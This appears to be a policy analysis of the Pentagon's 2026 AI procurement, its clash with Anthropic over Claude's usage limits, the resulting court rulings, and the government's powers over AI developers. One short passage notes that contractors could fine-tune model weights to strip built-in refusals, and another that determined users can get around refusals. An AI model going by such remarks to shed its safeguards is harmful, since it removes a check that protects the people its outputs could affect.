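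Classified work needs separate agreements. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies to put their AI products on its classified networks: SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. The deals cover Impact Level 6, for secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official name for the most classified systems. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that all eight companies' products were approved for both levels, but DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether all of them had full authorization yet. The Pentagon did not answer DefenseScoop's questions.

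Anthropic was not among the eight because of a dispute with the Pentagon over Claude's terms of use. By September, Maven was running ChatGPT and Grok but not Claude, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

### Orders to make suppliers replaceable

Under two policy documents from 2026, commercial models are the normal choice and should be easy to replace. In a strategy memo on January 9, the Department of War (2026) ordered its AI office to arrange for the military to get the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who signed the memo, made this a "primary procurement criterion". He also told program managers to insist on modular designs, documented well enough for an outside company to connect a new part without the main contractor's help.

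President Trump signed the second document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), in June. It blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and gives agencies 120 days to update their buying procedures so they can quickly adopt models from several vendors. Agencies may adapt commercial or open-source AI, or develop their own where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable.

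NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company has the capability to disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system on which the military depends without the government's knowledge and approval. A contract clause can forbid a company to use that capability, but to remove it the Pentagon would have to run its own copy of the model on computers that the developer cannot reach.

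The Pentagon is still slow to deploy commercial models. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the service on February 9, almost seven months before staff could use it. The 30-day rule is hard to judge from this delay, because a new supplier needs more security checks than a new version of an approved model. But Stanley said in September that the full process, from a call for proposals to permission to run on Pentagon networks, "could be 18 months". By then, even the best model available at the start would be far out of date, unless the supplier could update it during the process.

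The modular design rule may be the more important of the two. Several labs already compete to sell language models, so the Pentagon can change models if its software allows it. Palantir has no equivalent rival inside Maven. The company says its software works with many different models, which makes the labs easier to replace but could make the Pentagon more dependent on Palantir.

### What the alternatives would fix

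Using several suppliers protects the Pentagon if one lab falls behind, suffers an outage or refuses a particular use. Michael told Vincent that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute with Anthropic, since any lab can lose its lead. He also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok faster than both. Michael is responsible for the change and has reason to praise it, but his argument about labs losing their lead holds regardless. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon adviser, says that comparing several models' answers also helps people learn that the models do not all work the same way.

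The Pentagon has eight classified agreements, but they offer limited variety because only OpenAI, Google and SpaceX provide leading closed models, which customers can use but not download. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are included largely for their cloud services. Each added model also needs its own security approval and integration before the Pentagon can use it in a crisis.

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers learned in training, so the Pentagon could keep a copy on its own computers. The developer could not then withdraw it, change it or enforce a usage policy by cutting off access. Michael described open-source models as a new effort for the department when he announced the May agreements. Nvidia and Reflection, two of the eight companies, work on open-weight models.

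Using open-weight models would mean some loss of performance, which matters most in work against an opponent. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lag by six to seven months in cyber ability. The leader among them is Chinese, so American ones are probably further behind. The Pentagon's own delays would add to this lag, because open-weight models need security approval too.

With open weights, the Pentagon can keep a model it already has, but the developer can stop publishing weights for new models at any time. The Pentagon would also still need chips and data centers to run the model.

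Fine-tuning gives a finished model extra training on specialized material. It costs much less than training a new model and can teach the model military vocabulary, document formats and procedures. Stanley expects the Pentagon to adopt commercial models and customize them with its own data.

Fine-tuning makes a model fit the Pentagon's needs better but does not change who owns it. If the underlying model is closed, the Pentagon still needs the developer's permission and help, and it must repeat the tuning and testing whenever it moves to a new version. It can reuse the training data, so owning the data is more valuable than owning the tuned model. The need for secure computing is another obstacle, because the most useful military data is classified. James Mazol, a senior research official at the Pentagon, told an audience in September that the department cannot use commercial data centers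 to train a model on classified data.

If the government trained its own models, agencies would choose the training data, own the models and set the rules for them. They already do something like this on a smaller scale. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produced computer-vision models for Maven, though contractors also contributed. These models need to recognize only certain kinds of objects, and the military has plenty of its own images for them.

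A leading general-purpose language model is a much larger undertaking, as the labs' research costs show. A smaller model for one kind of classified document would be affordable, but it would supplement the commercial models rather than replace them. The government would still buy its chips from private suppliers. Mazol expects contractors to run the machines even at the government-owned data centers that the Pentagon wants Congress to fund.

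### Is renting a good bargain?

Stanley calls the Pentagon "a commercial-first organization" and prefers licensing software to owning it because the supplier then handles development. The price supports this view, since the four July 2025 contracts have a combined ceiling of $800 million, about 4 percent of what OpenAI alone spent on research that year. Hegseth's January memo similarly sets out a plan to "leverage the hundreds of billions" that private investors are putting into AI.

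Buying commercial models should also keep the military current, since the labs improve their products for all their customers. So far that has been only partly true. The official who works faster at home shows how much of the benefit the Pentagon can lose before a model reaches its users. But slow approval would also delay a model the government built itself, so it is more a reason to fix the approval process than to stop buying commercial models.

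Toh and Mullins accept that buying commercial technology can save money when agencies do it well. But they object that commercial AI now shapes decisions about whom to strike and how many civilians might die, while the Pentagon has little ability to examine or control the models and data behind those decisions because it rents the technology. Researchers at the Pentagon's National Defense University similarly argue, in a paper for the university's Institute for National Strategic Studies, that putting commercial language models on military networks changes who holds decision-making authority in war.

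Toh and Ayoub question whether the Pentagon can get the data it needs to test proprietary systems properly. The Pentagon could partly fix this by requiring testing access in its contracts. Other problems they describe come from the government itself. The Pentagon keeps its lists of military AI systems secret and has cut back its offices for testing weapons and assessing civilian harm. If it trained its own models under the same secrecy, the public might learn even less about them than it does about Claude or ChatGPT, which outsiders can at least try.

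The evidence that companies influence military policy is stronger than the evidence that they influence particular operations. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* examined nine AI firms with Pentagon work and found that their yearly spending on defense lobbying had grown from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade, which is still modest compared with what the large weapons makers spend. The Army has also sworn in four technology executives as officers to help it modernize, including Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer. These ties give Congress a reason to want evaluations of Maven from people with no stake in the results, though they don't prove that it was a bad purchase.

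Michael and his critics Toh and Mullins both think that no single private company should be able to set the military's rules. Michael wants to buy from more companies. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own expertise, starting with the data systems that feed the models, and they accept that this would be slower and more expensive at first.

Michael's approach suits language models, which several companies sell and which improve every few months. The argument for government expertise is stronger for data and the software that organizes it, because the Pentagon has the fewest alternatives there. Its commitments in that area are still growing. A wider licensing arrangement for Maven took effect on October 1, and the Marine Corps is now extending accounts across the service, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026).

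## How much leverage does the Pentagon get from buying AI?

The Pentagon's AI purchases alone give it little leverage over a frontier lab. In February 2026, Anthropic risked losing an agreement worth up to $200 million rather than drop two limits on how the military could use its models. The Pentagon found other suppliers and threatened Anthropic's sales to other customers, which were worth far more than the agreement. That threat relied on procurement law and the Pentagon's position as a customer of many other companies, and little on its AI budget.

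### What each side stands to lose

Each side's leverage in a negotiation depends on how badly off it would be if the talks failed. A seller that gets most of its revenue from one customer usually has to accept that customer's terms, while one with plenty of other customers can refuse. The buyer's leverage depends on whether another supplier can do the job and how long switching would take.

Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon ran for two years, so it could bring in at most $100 million a year on average. *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*, a 2026 blog essay, puts Anthropic's annualized revenue in February 2026 at about $14 billion. The agreement could therefore supply at most 0.7 percent of revenue, or less than three days of sales. (Setting the full $200 million against one year of revenue gives 1.4 percent, which is twice the true share.)

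The share soon became smaller. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, an annual pace of $46.4 billion, and $100 million is about 0.2 percent of that annual figure.

The profit at stake was lower still. Anthropic took in $2.08 for every dollar it spent on computing that quarter, so $100 million of sales would leave about $52 million after computing costs, and less after staff and other expenses. Because the industry was short of computing power, Anthropic could probably have sold the freed capacity to someone else. A concession that drove away a few large customers or senior researchers could easily have cost more than the agreement was worth.

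The Pentagon's position was much stronger in a gradual break with Anthropic than in a sudden one. Claude had been the first frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks, so losing it overnight would have hurt. But Google, OpenAI and xAI had agreements of the same size and could take over within months.

### The dispute over two restrictions

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

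In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot site. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January 2026, Hegseth extended the demand to the whole industry by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

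Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the two restrictions in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, the company worried that existing law was not written with AI in mind. For example, an agency might lawfully buy location records from a data broker and use AI to piece together the movements of millions of people.

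Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the military had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that was true, the restrictions on these uses would have had little effect on the military at the time. But laws and policies can change during a contract, and the two sides disagreed about who should decide what Claude could do after such a change.

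Michael also worried about delay. He said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. Having to make that call would be a serious problem for a commander in the middle of an operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any role in military decisions beyond its usage policy.

Another dispute concerned the January 3 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation, which made him doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Before the Pentagon acted against the company, Amodei had told it that Anthropic did not object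 to that use.

On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which would hold a veto over it. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it refused, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier on security grounds. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions.

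Amodei refused on February 26. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help the military switch to another supplier.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He announced the designation and said that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any commercial business with Anthropic, but that the company would keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months.

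Hegseth's order to contractors could have hurt Anthropic far more than the loss of the agreement. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the Pentagon, and Anthropic rents computing power from all three. Read literally, the order would have cut Anthropic off from most of the computers it needs to operate.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and within days the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

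### Two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had designated it under two procurement laws. Judge Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures before her on March 26. Her injunction left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and switch to other companies by ordinary lawful means.

In the other case, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit declined on April 8 to suspend the designation under the other law. With the country at war, the judges gave more weight to military needs than to the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted by Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon could therefore keep excluding Claude despite Lin's injunction.

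The final rulings also went in opposite directions:

| Government action | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Trump's order that all agencies stop using Anthropic's technology | Lin blocked it on August 27 |
| Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic | Lin blocked it on August 27 |
| Designation under the older procurement law | Lin struck it down on August 27 |
| Designation under a 2018 procurement law | The D.C. Circuit upheld it on September 25, by two votes to one |

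Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public. She relied heavily on timing. The Pentagon had worked with Anthropic for two years under the same restrictions without recording any supply-chain concern. Michael finished his four-page risk memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result, and much of it complained about Anthropic's statements to the press. Lin also thought Michael's "very close" email made little sense if he believed the company might sabotage military software.

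The D.C. Circuit rejected this explanation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on AI policy. The majority also held that a supplier can be a risk under the 2018 law without any bad motive, because the law's definition depends on the supplier's conduct rather than its reasons.

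The judges also weighed the technical risk differently. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. By the time Lin ruled, the government had largely dropped that claim, because Anthropic could not see the military's prompts or alter or shut down a model already running on the Pentagon's systems. The government argued instead that Anthropic might build unwanted behavior into a future version.

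Lin was not persuaded, partly because the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The D.C. Circuit majority thought the risk was real because Anthropic shapes each new model through training, and the military "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A supplier can therefore have leverage over a customer that needs the next version, even if the supplier cannot switch off the current one.

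In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that Congress wrote the law to address deceptive or subversive acts, not a contractor that openly enforces limits in its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

Supporters of the Pentagon say a ruling about motives leaves a practical problem unsolved. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude in non-military work, as Hegseth's original order would have done.

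On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the request because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it.

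### How hard was Claude to replace?

The Pentagon's plan for breaking with Anthropic suggests that it could not replace Claude immediately. Hegseth called the company's conduct a "betrayal" but still required six more months of service. With an equally good substitute ready, the Pentagon would have had little reason to keep using a supplier it considered a security risk.

Toh and Mullins cite March news reports that military users were struggling to remove Claude from important systems. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members had built Claude into products for the government and would have to redesign them to keep their Pentagon contracts. But one of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, so replacement was possible for at least some civilian tasks.

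Michael said that Maven had dropped Claude by September and that its users were happier as a result, but he was judging a change he had led. In October, Toh and Mullins still thought it unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. The user complaints they cite date from the first weeks of the transition. A comparison of the same military tasks before and after the switch would be better evidence than either account.

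The Pentagon could probably remove Claude from its main systems in about six months, though the expense and loss of performance are unknown. That was quick enough to make Hegseth's threat to leave believable, but slow enough that Anthropic could have caused real trouble by withdrawing at once. Amodei gave up much of that bargaining power by offering an orderly handover.

The government also remained interested in Anthropic's newest work. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity skills, and began giving government agencies access. News reports in Lin's court record indicated that the National Security Agency had started to deploy it. That agency is part of the Pentagon, which was removing Claude at the time. Anthropic was easy enough to replace for summarizing documents and answering questions, but apparently much harder to replace for a capability that its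 competitors lacked.

### What the dispute cost Anthropic

The most frequently quoted estimate of the damage comes from Anthropic. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. In Lin's court, however, the figure was a forecast. Anthropic expected that if all the government's measures stayed in force, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and "multiple billions of dollars" of total revenue in 2026.

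Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the most that the Pentagon agreement could bring in each year, so most of it would have to come from other customers. The blog essay on AI labs as defense contractors estimates, without giving a source, that Anthropic got 2 percent of its revenue from government, which would be about $280 million a year at February's pace. The forecast makes sense only if private companies, many of them with Pentagon contracts, also stopped buying from Anthropic.

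The Pentagon's overall budget therefore mattered more in this dispute than its AI budget. A bank or an aircraft maker that spends a few million dollars a year on Claude would not risk a much larger defense contract to keep it. If the law lets the Pentagon make companies choose between their defense contracts and an AI developer's products, it can pressure that developer without buying any AI.

More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the measures. Defense contractors began reviewing their use of Claude, and many looked to end it. But the company's total revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. Investors put $65 billion into the company in May, and the November share sale valued it at $1.5 trillion.

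The government pointed to Anthropic's rising valuation as evidence that it had suffered no serious harm. Lin replied that her injunction had protected the company since March. Growth on that scale rules out a crippling loss, but Anthropic might have grown even faster without the dispute, and its results under the injunction do not show what Hegseth's full order would have done. Anthropic was also unusually well placed to refuse, and a lab with flat sales and little cash might have given in.

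The September ruling has renewed the pressure on contractors. It covers only Claude's use in Pentagon systems and work for the Pentagon, but some companies may find it simpler to drop Claude altogether than to keep it out of their defense work. Lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider dropping it, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The ruling may also make contractors more careful about taking disputes with the Pentagon to the press (Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*).

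### What the other labs accepted

On February 27, hours after Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the department had "displayed a deep respect for safety". Google, SpaceX and others followed with agreements for classified use, announced on May 1.

The full contracts are not public, so their terms are hard to compare with Anthropic's. Hegseth's January order requires "any lawful use" language in all AI contracts, and the new agreements presumably include it. Toh and Mullins conclude that the deals appear to give the military more control over how it uses the models than Anthropic would allow.

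OpenAI apparently kept some protection in another form. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei wrote that the "safety layer" OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on was "safety theater," and he accused both of lying about it. Amodei was describing a competitor that had just taken over his company's business, so his remark is poor evidence of how well the safeguards work. It does suggest that the labs differed over both whether and how to limit military use.

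A model trained to refuse certain requests may block a dangerous use immediately, but it can also refuse a legitimate one, and a determined user may find a way around it. A contract can clearly forbid the use, but enforcing it depends on someone noticing a violation. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, so its two contractual restrictions relied largely on the Pentagon's willingness to follow them.

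#### Why did they agree?

The money in the 2025 agreements does not explain why OpenAI accepted terms that Anthropic refused. Both companies' agreements had a $200 million ceiling. If OpenAI's also ran for two years, it could bring in about 0.8 percent of the company's 2025 revenue each year, compared with 0.7 percent for Anthropic. Google also agreed, although the share would be far smaller for Google.

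Future sales are a better financial reason. The blog essay argues that government work offers steady income over many years, and that a supplier becomes hard to remove once its product is part of a classified system. A supplier also needs separate facilities and staff with security clearances, which take an average of 243 days to process. A lab that makes these investments early has an advantage over later arrivals. Anthropic's removal weakens this argument somewhat, because the company had that advantage and lost it within months.

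Competition probably mattered more. Anthropic's refusal opened a place on the classified networks that several companies could fill. Another lab that refused could expect the Pentagon to turn to the next one, so it would lose the business without preventing the military use. The labs could have avoided this only by insisting on the same terms together, and such an agreement among competitors might have raised antitrust questions.

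After February 27, refusing the Pentagon also carried an obvious political risk. Trump's order covered every federal agency, so a company that refused could lose its civilian government customers as well. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have large federal cloud businesses, and SpaceX has large contracts with NASA. OpenAI probably had less civilian government business to lose, but the government had just threatened a competitor's private sales too.

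However, some companies were moving toward military work well before the ultimatum. Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. OpenAI had already appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, to its board. The companies' leaders may have believed that elected officials and the law should set the limits on military AI. In that case, accepting "all lawful uses" would have been a small concession.

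Some OpenAI and Google employees disagreed and filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Employee protests had led Google to leave Project Maven in 2018, but this time employee opposition did not stop Google from signing. None of this evidence shows which reason was decisive for each company, but competition and access to government business fit the timing better than the value of the original agreements does.

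### Is defense money reshaping technology companies?

Reason's *The Pentagon Is Eating Silicon Valley* (2026), a review of the journalist Sharon Weinberger's book *Valley of Death*, argues that military spending is drawing technology companies away from consumers and toward government contracts. A venture capitalist told Weinberger that five years earlier, all of his drone companies had been trying to sell delivery drones to Walmart. He said they now put the military first and get "90 percent of their revenue" from it.

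That describes a real change in the drone business, but revenue figures show how poorly it fits the AI labs. The blog essay gives these shares:

| Company | Revenue from government or defense |
|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | 92.5% |
| RTX | 55% |
| Palantir | 53.7% |
| Boeing | 35.8% |
| OpenAI | 5% |
| Anthropic | 2% |

The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are unsourced estimates from early 2026, and Anthropic's commercial sales have grown rapidly since then. The estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more to put either lab in Palantir's position. Government customers supplied 58.2 percent of Palantir's revenue in 2021, and that share fell as its commercial business grew.

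The Pentagon is a small customer for the cloud companies as well. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle received a combined $3.9 billion in orders during the first three years of their shared Pentagon cloud contract, or about $1.3 billion a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon spent $1.3 billion on capital projects every day and a half.

The Pentagon can influence companies in ways that revenue does not measure. A company may hire former officials, create a classified division or drop a rule against weapons work in the hope of military sales, even if those sales never become a large part of its business. Google's change to its principles mattered even though the Pentagon provides little of its income. But the products come mainly from the commercial market. An official told CNN that the AI tools at US Special Operations Command were "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing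 lipstick".

Buying AI gives the Pentagon the most leverage over smaller companies with few other buyers. A drone maker that gets 90 percent of its revenue from the military could not afford to refuse a contract term as Anthropic did, even if the Pentagon never threatened to designate it a supply chain risk.

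## What powers over AI developers does the government have besides buying from them?

The federal government has strong legal powers to block an AI developer's sales but much weaker powers to direct what the developer builds. These powers do not depend on the size of the Pentagon's AI budget, though some are of little use without money to spend.

| Power | What the government can do | Use on AI companies so far | Blocks or directs? |
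|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (DPA) orders | Put its orders first, and perhaps force a company to accept them | A threat against Anthropic in 2026 | Directs |
| DPA information demands | Require reports from companies | Safety-test reports in 2024 | Directs, but only reporting |
| Supply-chain-risk exclusion | Keep a product out of defense work | Anthropic in 2026 | Blocks |
| Export controls | Stop sales of chips or models abroad | AI chips since 2022 | Blocks |
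| Emergency economic powers | Stop dealings that involve foreign interests | A proposed reporting rule for cloud companies | Blocks |
| Secrecy rules and clearances | Decide who can do classified work | Routine for military suppliers | Blocks |
| Federal land and permits | Speed up or delay data centers | Offers of federal sites | Mostly blocks |
| Loans and ownership stakes | Offer money with conditions | A stake in the chipmaker Intel | Directs, if the company agrees |

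A power to block can also help the government direct a company, if officials offer to lift the block in return for something else.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, during the Korean War. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that Title I of the act contains two different powers. The first lets the president put defense orders ahead of a company's other orders. The government uses it regularly, including for software and IT services. An AI developer short of computing power would have to serve the Pentagon before its other customers. The Pentagon would still have to pay, so getting priority for Nvidia's chips would do little for a data center plan that Congress has not funded.

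The second power lets the president make a company accept a contract. It also lets him "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for national defense. The government used this power to ration aluminum and copper in the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so courts have had few chances to define its limits.

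One limit is a scarcity test, which according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) requires the president to find that a material is scarce and essential to defense, and that meeting defense needs any other way would seriously disrupt the civilian market. As worded, the law applies this test to controls on a material's general distribution, so it might not cover an order to one company. If it did, the government would have trouble arguing that Claude is scarce, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that the Pentagon has many other vendors.

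Title VII of the Defense Production Act allows the government to demand information. President Biden used it to make AI developers report on their largest training runs and share safety test results (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). Such reports tell the government what a lab is doing but give it no say over the work. President Trump revoked the order requiring them in January 2025, but a later president could issue a similar one.

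Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production, but companies can turn the money down. The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for DPA activities in FY2027, including $6.8 billion for critical chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic materials and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions. Much of this year's financing has gone to energy, including a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). These projects could help data centers indirectly, but they don't give officials control over AI labs.

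Direct purchases and subsidies under Title III also need an act of Congress if they exceed $50 million for a single industrial shortfall, although the president can waive some requirements. The four largest hyperscalers together spend that much on capital projects about every half hour.

#### Threatening to use it

Baker argues that having the authority can be "sufficient leverage to achieve a result through consultation". The evidence from AI companies is mixed. When Hegseth raised the Defense Production Act in his February dispute with Anthropic, the company still refused his terms, and the administration turned to a supply-chain-risk designation instead.

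In November 2026 the Washington Post, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Hegseth and other Pentagon leaders had discussed using the act to pressure Nvidia's board as it decided whether to bring back its former chief executive, Jensen Huang. A Pentagon official said the discussions "never happened" (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*).

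The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* points out that the DPA does not let a president choose a private company's executives. But an unnamed administration official said the act could force Nvidia to move production to military projects, which would cut its profits. If the Post's account is right, officials considered using a lawful power over production to get Huang reinstated, which the law does not let them order. The board did reinstate him, and Trump said he had "convinced them", so the president's phone calls may have been enough without the act.

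#### The act may lapse

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it. The stopgap funding law that Trump signed on September 2 runs through December 11, 2026, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of the draft of that law, gives the DPA the same expiry date. Congress has missed such a deadline before, letting the act lapse from the end of September 2025 until November.

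Some sections of the Defense Production Act have no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). They include the government's power to review foreign investment in American companies. The power to make companies fill defense orders first would lapse if Congress did not reauthorize the act.

### Could the government make a lab train a model?

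No power in the table clearly lets the government force a lab to train a model. Title I of the DPA comes closest, but whether it applies depends on what officials demand.

If the Pentagon wanted an existing model without the developer's usage restrictions, it could argue that the product is unchanged and only the terms of sale differ. The developer could reply that the restrictions are part of the service and that it sells no unrestricted version. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the DPA applies to AI, says neither argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein, who quotes Bullock, thinks the breadth of the allocation power favors the government.

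An order to retrain the model would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. But government agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, have said that the Defense Production Act can require companies to accept contracts for things they do not ordinarily make. The act's definition of "services" also includes developing critical technology, and the government could describe retraining that way.

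Baker takes the narrower view that Congress would have stated such a sweeping power clearly if it had meant to grant it. Government regulations partly support him, because they let a company reject a priority order for something it does not supply unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Courts have also become skeptical when presidents claim vast powers under vague laws, and the Supreme Court struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs partly for that reason.

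The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge in New York refused one request because Congress had not given the courts that authority. The government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act, which lets it compel companies, but a judge might still hesitate to make a company build something at odds with its product.

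Free speech is another obstacle. *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), by Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, argues that the First Amendment protects much of what AI models produce. If so, a lab could object that forced retraining makes it express views it rejects. Peter Salib's *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) argues the opposite, on the grounds that no person is communicating through the output. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized some choices that social media platforms make through algorithms as protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that principle goes.

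Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker, see Hegseth's DPA threat as an attempt to make Anthropic redesign its product's safety features, and call it probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in US history. Rozenshtein thinks the Pentagon was more likely asking only for different contract terms, which fits the "all lawful uses" clause it had proposed. He later filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which makes his view that the government would have the advantage on contract terms somewhat more credible.

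I think a court would probably refuse to enforce a retraining order. Even if the court enforced it, the government would struggle to get a good model out of an unwilling lab. The researchers could resign, and officials would have trouble telling a poor effort from an honest failure, because training runs often fall short of their designers' expectations.

A copy of the model's weights would be more useful to the Pentagon than a training run that the developer carried out unwillingly. The Pentagon's own contractors could fine-tune the model and weaken its built-in refusals for a small fraction of what it cost to train. Whether the allocation power covers a demand for weights is also unsettled.

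### Excluding a supplier

The Pentagon used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The older one, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from contracts for sensitive national security systems. The other, section 4713 of Title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and other agencies can use it too. Both laws cover the risk of sabotage and of hidden or unwanted functions in a product.

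The older law defines the risk as an "adversary" tampering with a system, while the 2018 law says "any person", a term that fits an American lab in an open contract dispute much more easily. In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law.

Even with a valid designation, the Pentagon's power to exclude a supplier has legal limits. The law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher, in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (2026), concluded in March that section 3252 did not support Hegseth's claim that contractors must end all business with Anthropic. Under that section, the Pentagon may bar a contractor from using Claude in its work on a missile, for example, but not in its payroll department. In a second article for Lawfare, Rozenshtein also concluded that the designation went beyond the law, but accepted that Claude raised some genuine concerns about the supplier's reliability.

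### Export controls and emergency powers

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license to send sensitive technology abroad. The department has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 and can change the rules quickly. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) reports that the department issued an interim final rule in November 2026 to close a loophole in the chip controls. An interim final rule can take effect before the public comments on it.

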